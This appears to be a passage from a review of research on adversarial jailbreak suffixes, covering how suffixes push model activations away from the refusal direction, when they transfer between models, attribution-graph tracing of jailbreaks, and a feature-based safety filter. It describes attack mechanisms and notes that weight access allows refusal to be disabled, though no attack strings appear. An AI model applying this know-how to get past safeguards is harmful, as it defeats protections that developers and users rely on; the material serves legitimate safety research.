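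A regression then estimated how each number affects the odds that a suffix works on a new request. The coefficients in the table are for an increase of one standard deviation.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
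| Share of variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

With the other two numbers at their averages, a coefficient of 1.06 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9, and one of 3.61 by about 37. The push has the largest effect in every model except Vicuna, where the request matters more. The sideways shift raises the odds in two models and lowers them in the other two. The similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explains less than 5% of the variation in every model.

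These associations are strong, but the shift in activation is measured on the same prompt whose outcome it predicts. Just before the reply, the model's activation already contains much of what determines whether it will refuse. A smaller component along the refusal direction at that point may therefore describe the attack's success more than explain it.

Ball and colleagues therefore ran two interventions. They first rephrased the requests, expecting that versions closer to the refusal direction would be harder to attack. The correlation was negative, as predicted, but weak: −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2, or about 1% and 3% of the variation. They then changed the suffix search to favour a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six versions of the search raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, while the versions that favoured the push most heavily lowered it to about 1%.

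Both effects are statistically detectable or at least in the expected direction, but they are much smaller than the regression suggests. The interventions may have been too weak to move the activations far, and the push may be partly a by-product of whatever makes a suffix succeed.

### Are suffixes universal?

Meade and colleagues found that suffixes transferred inconsistently among 13 open models, and they attribute much of the inconsistency to how developers trained those models. Suffixes made with the model combinations that had worked best for Zou and colleagues did not, on average, increase harmful replies from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling. All three had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions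 of Llama 2.

Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies were far more vulnerable. One such model, trained on replies from Llama 2, gave harmful answers to 0.2% of plain harmful requests, about as few as Llama 2 itself. Yet the search quickly found suffixes that made it comply. On these models, a suffix fitted to 25 requests usually worked on new ones, including requests on different subjects. A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

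The disagreement with the other studies is smaller than the titles suggest. Meade and colleagues deny that suffixes transfer reliably between models, while Ben-Tov and colleagues mostly study how one suffix works on many requests to the same model. Even across requests to one model, "universal" is an overstatement, because Ben-Tov and colleagues' strongest suffixes failed on at least 40% of requests.

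Ball and colleagues tested both kinds of transfer. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the regression gave roughly the same pattern as within Qwen. Transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 succeeded too rarely for the regression to find any significant effect. This fits Meade and colleagues' conclusion that transfer depends heavily on the target model.

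The studies also differ in how many suffixes they tried. Meade and colleagues made three for each model or combination of models, while Ball and colleagues made 10,000 for each model. A small sample shows what an attacker can expect from a typical search, while a large one is more likely to include a rare suffix that works widely. Meade and colleagues say they don't rule out that such suffixes exist, and one would be enough for an attacker who can test many candidates on the target.

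### Tracing a jailbreak through internal features

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace jailbreaks in more detail than single directions allow. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, they broke the computation of Llama-2-7B-chat into thousands of features, each meant to represent one recognisable pattern. They drew a graph with the features as nodes and estimated the influence of one feature on another by multiplying a gradient by an activation, which is the same calculation as gradient times embedding, applied inside the network.

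They compared the graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless request and a hand-written jailbreak. None of the jailbreaks used an adversarial suffix, and only four succeeded. Of four measures of how the graph changed, only path rerouting correlated significantly with success (correlation 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). Path rerouting is the average change in the strength of the 20 strongest paths. The number of suppressed features showed no relation to success.

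Wagle and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks route the computation around the model's safety mechanisms instead of switching them off, but four successful jailbreaks are too few to establish this. Each jailbreak also differed from its paired harmless prompt in wording and often in subject, which would change the computation's path whether or not the attack worked. Prompt style could also explain the result, since the bluntest kind of jailbreak never succeeded. Among prompts of the more successful style, a rerouting value of 0.8 separated successes from failures, but again only in a handful of cases.

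In their causal test, Wagle and colleagues switched off the three features that had grown most in each successful jailbreak compared with the harmless prompt, but the model didn't refuse in any of the four cases. They infer that the attack's effect is spread over many features. However, the result would be the same if the graph had identified the wrong features, and they didn't test intervening on the rerouted paths. They nevertheless write in the abstract that targeted interventions improved robustness.

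Another reason for caution about the features is that the graph relies on error terms, which make up for whatever the features fail to reproduce. With these terms, the graph's predictions matched the model's almost exactly. Without them, a standard measure of the mismatch rose from about 0.001 to 47. Wagle and colleagues take this as proof that the error terms are necessary, and they are, but it also means that the interpretable features alone are a very poor copy of the model. Much of what makes a jailbreak succeed could lie in the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

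### A safeguard built on internal features

A filter can make use of features that don't fully explain a model. Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built such a filter, *LLMSymGuard* (also known as ConceptGuard). It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the first block of Llama-3.2-1B as the model processed 1,500 harmful prompts.

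Of the 8,192 resulting features, only 473 were active often enough to keep, and 339 of those responded mainly to punctuation, stock phrases and the like. The other 134 responded to meaningful words, such as those about crime and the police. The filter applies simple rules to these 134 features, and its best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight of them are strongly active on the same token.

Aswal and Hudelot tested the rules on 250 harmful questions, reworded to hide their purpose, and 250 safe ones.

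| Safeguard | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B, a trained filter | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| LLMSymGuard, any one feature | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| LLMSymGuard, eight features on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |

The best rule catches twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard, but it blocks more than a fifth of the safe ones. If 1% of prompts were harmful, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. Aswal and Hudelot describe its false alarm rate as competitively low, which is hard to justify when Llama Guard raised no false alarms. They also appear to have chosen the thresholds using the same 500 prompts they tested the rule on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

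The rules are easy to read, but the features are hard to interpret. All 134 responded to several harmful themes, and 131 responded strongly to the broad category of illegal and dangerous activities. An operator could therefore see that eight features had fired without learning what was wrong with the prompt. The autoencoder was also trained only on harmful prompts, so its training did not push it to separate harmful subjects from harmless uses of the same words. This may be why almost every safe prompt activated at least one feature.

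A filter can work without a causal test because its features only need to correlate with harm. Showing that the features are the model's own jailbreak concepts would require a causal test, such as switching them on or off and seeing whether the model refuses. Aswal and Hudelot didn't do this, nor did they test the filter on adversarial suffixes or adaptive attacks. A gibberish suffix might not activate features for crime, although the request before it still could.

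### From small open models to deployed systems

The internal studies described here, apart from Arditi and colleagues' experiments, used models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. They also needed full access to the activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems. Evidence about those systems comes mainly from counting how often transferred suffixes succeed, and these counts are hard to interpret. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They draw no firm conclusions from either result, because a company may have patched its model against known suffixes and may use filters and instructions that outsiders can't see. The transfer rates from 2023 are therefore weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

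The mechanism may generalize to more models than the suffixes do. Ben-Tov and colleagues connect it to earlier evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If a larger model has the same weakness, an attack could exploit the template tokens in much the same way, even if it needed a different suffix. Control of those few tokens might not be enough against a model trained to recover and refuse later in its reply. The same may be true of models that reason at length before answering, which none of these experiments tested.

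The results apply most directly to models that anyone can download, because an attacker can run the search on the target itself. Suppressing dominance also helps least on these models. A company can build the defence into its own service, but people who run the model on their own computers can leave it out. They don't need a suffix either, since Arditi and colleagues showed that someone with access to the weights can disable refusal directly, with little effect on the model's other abilities.
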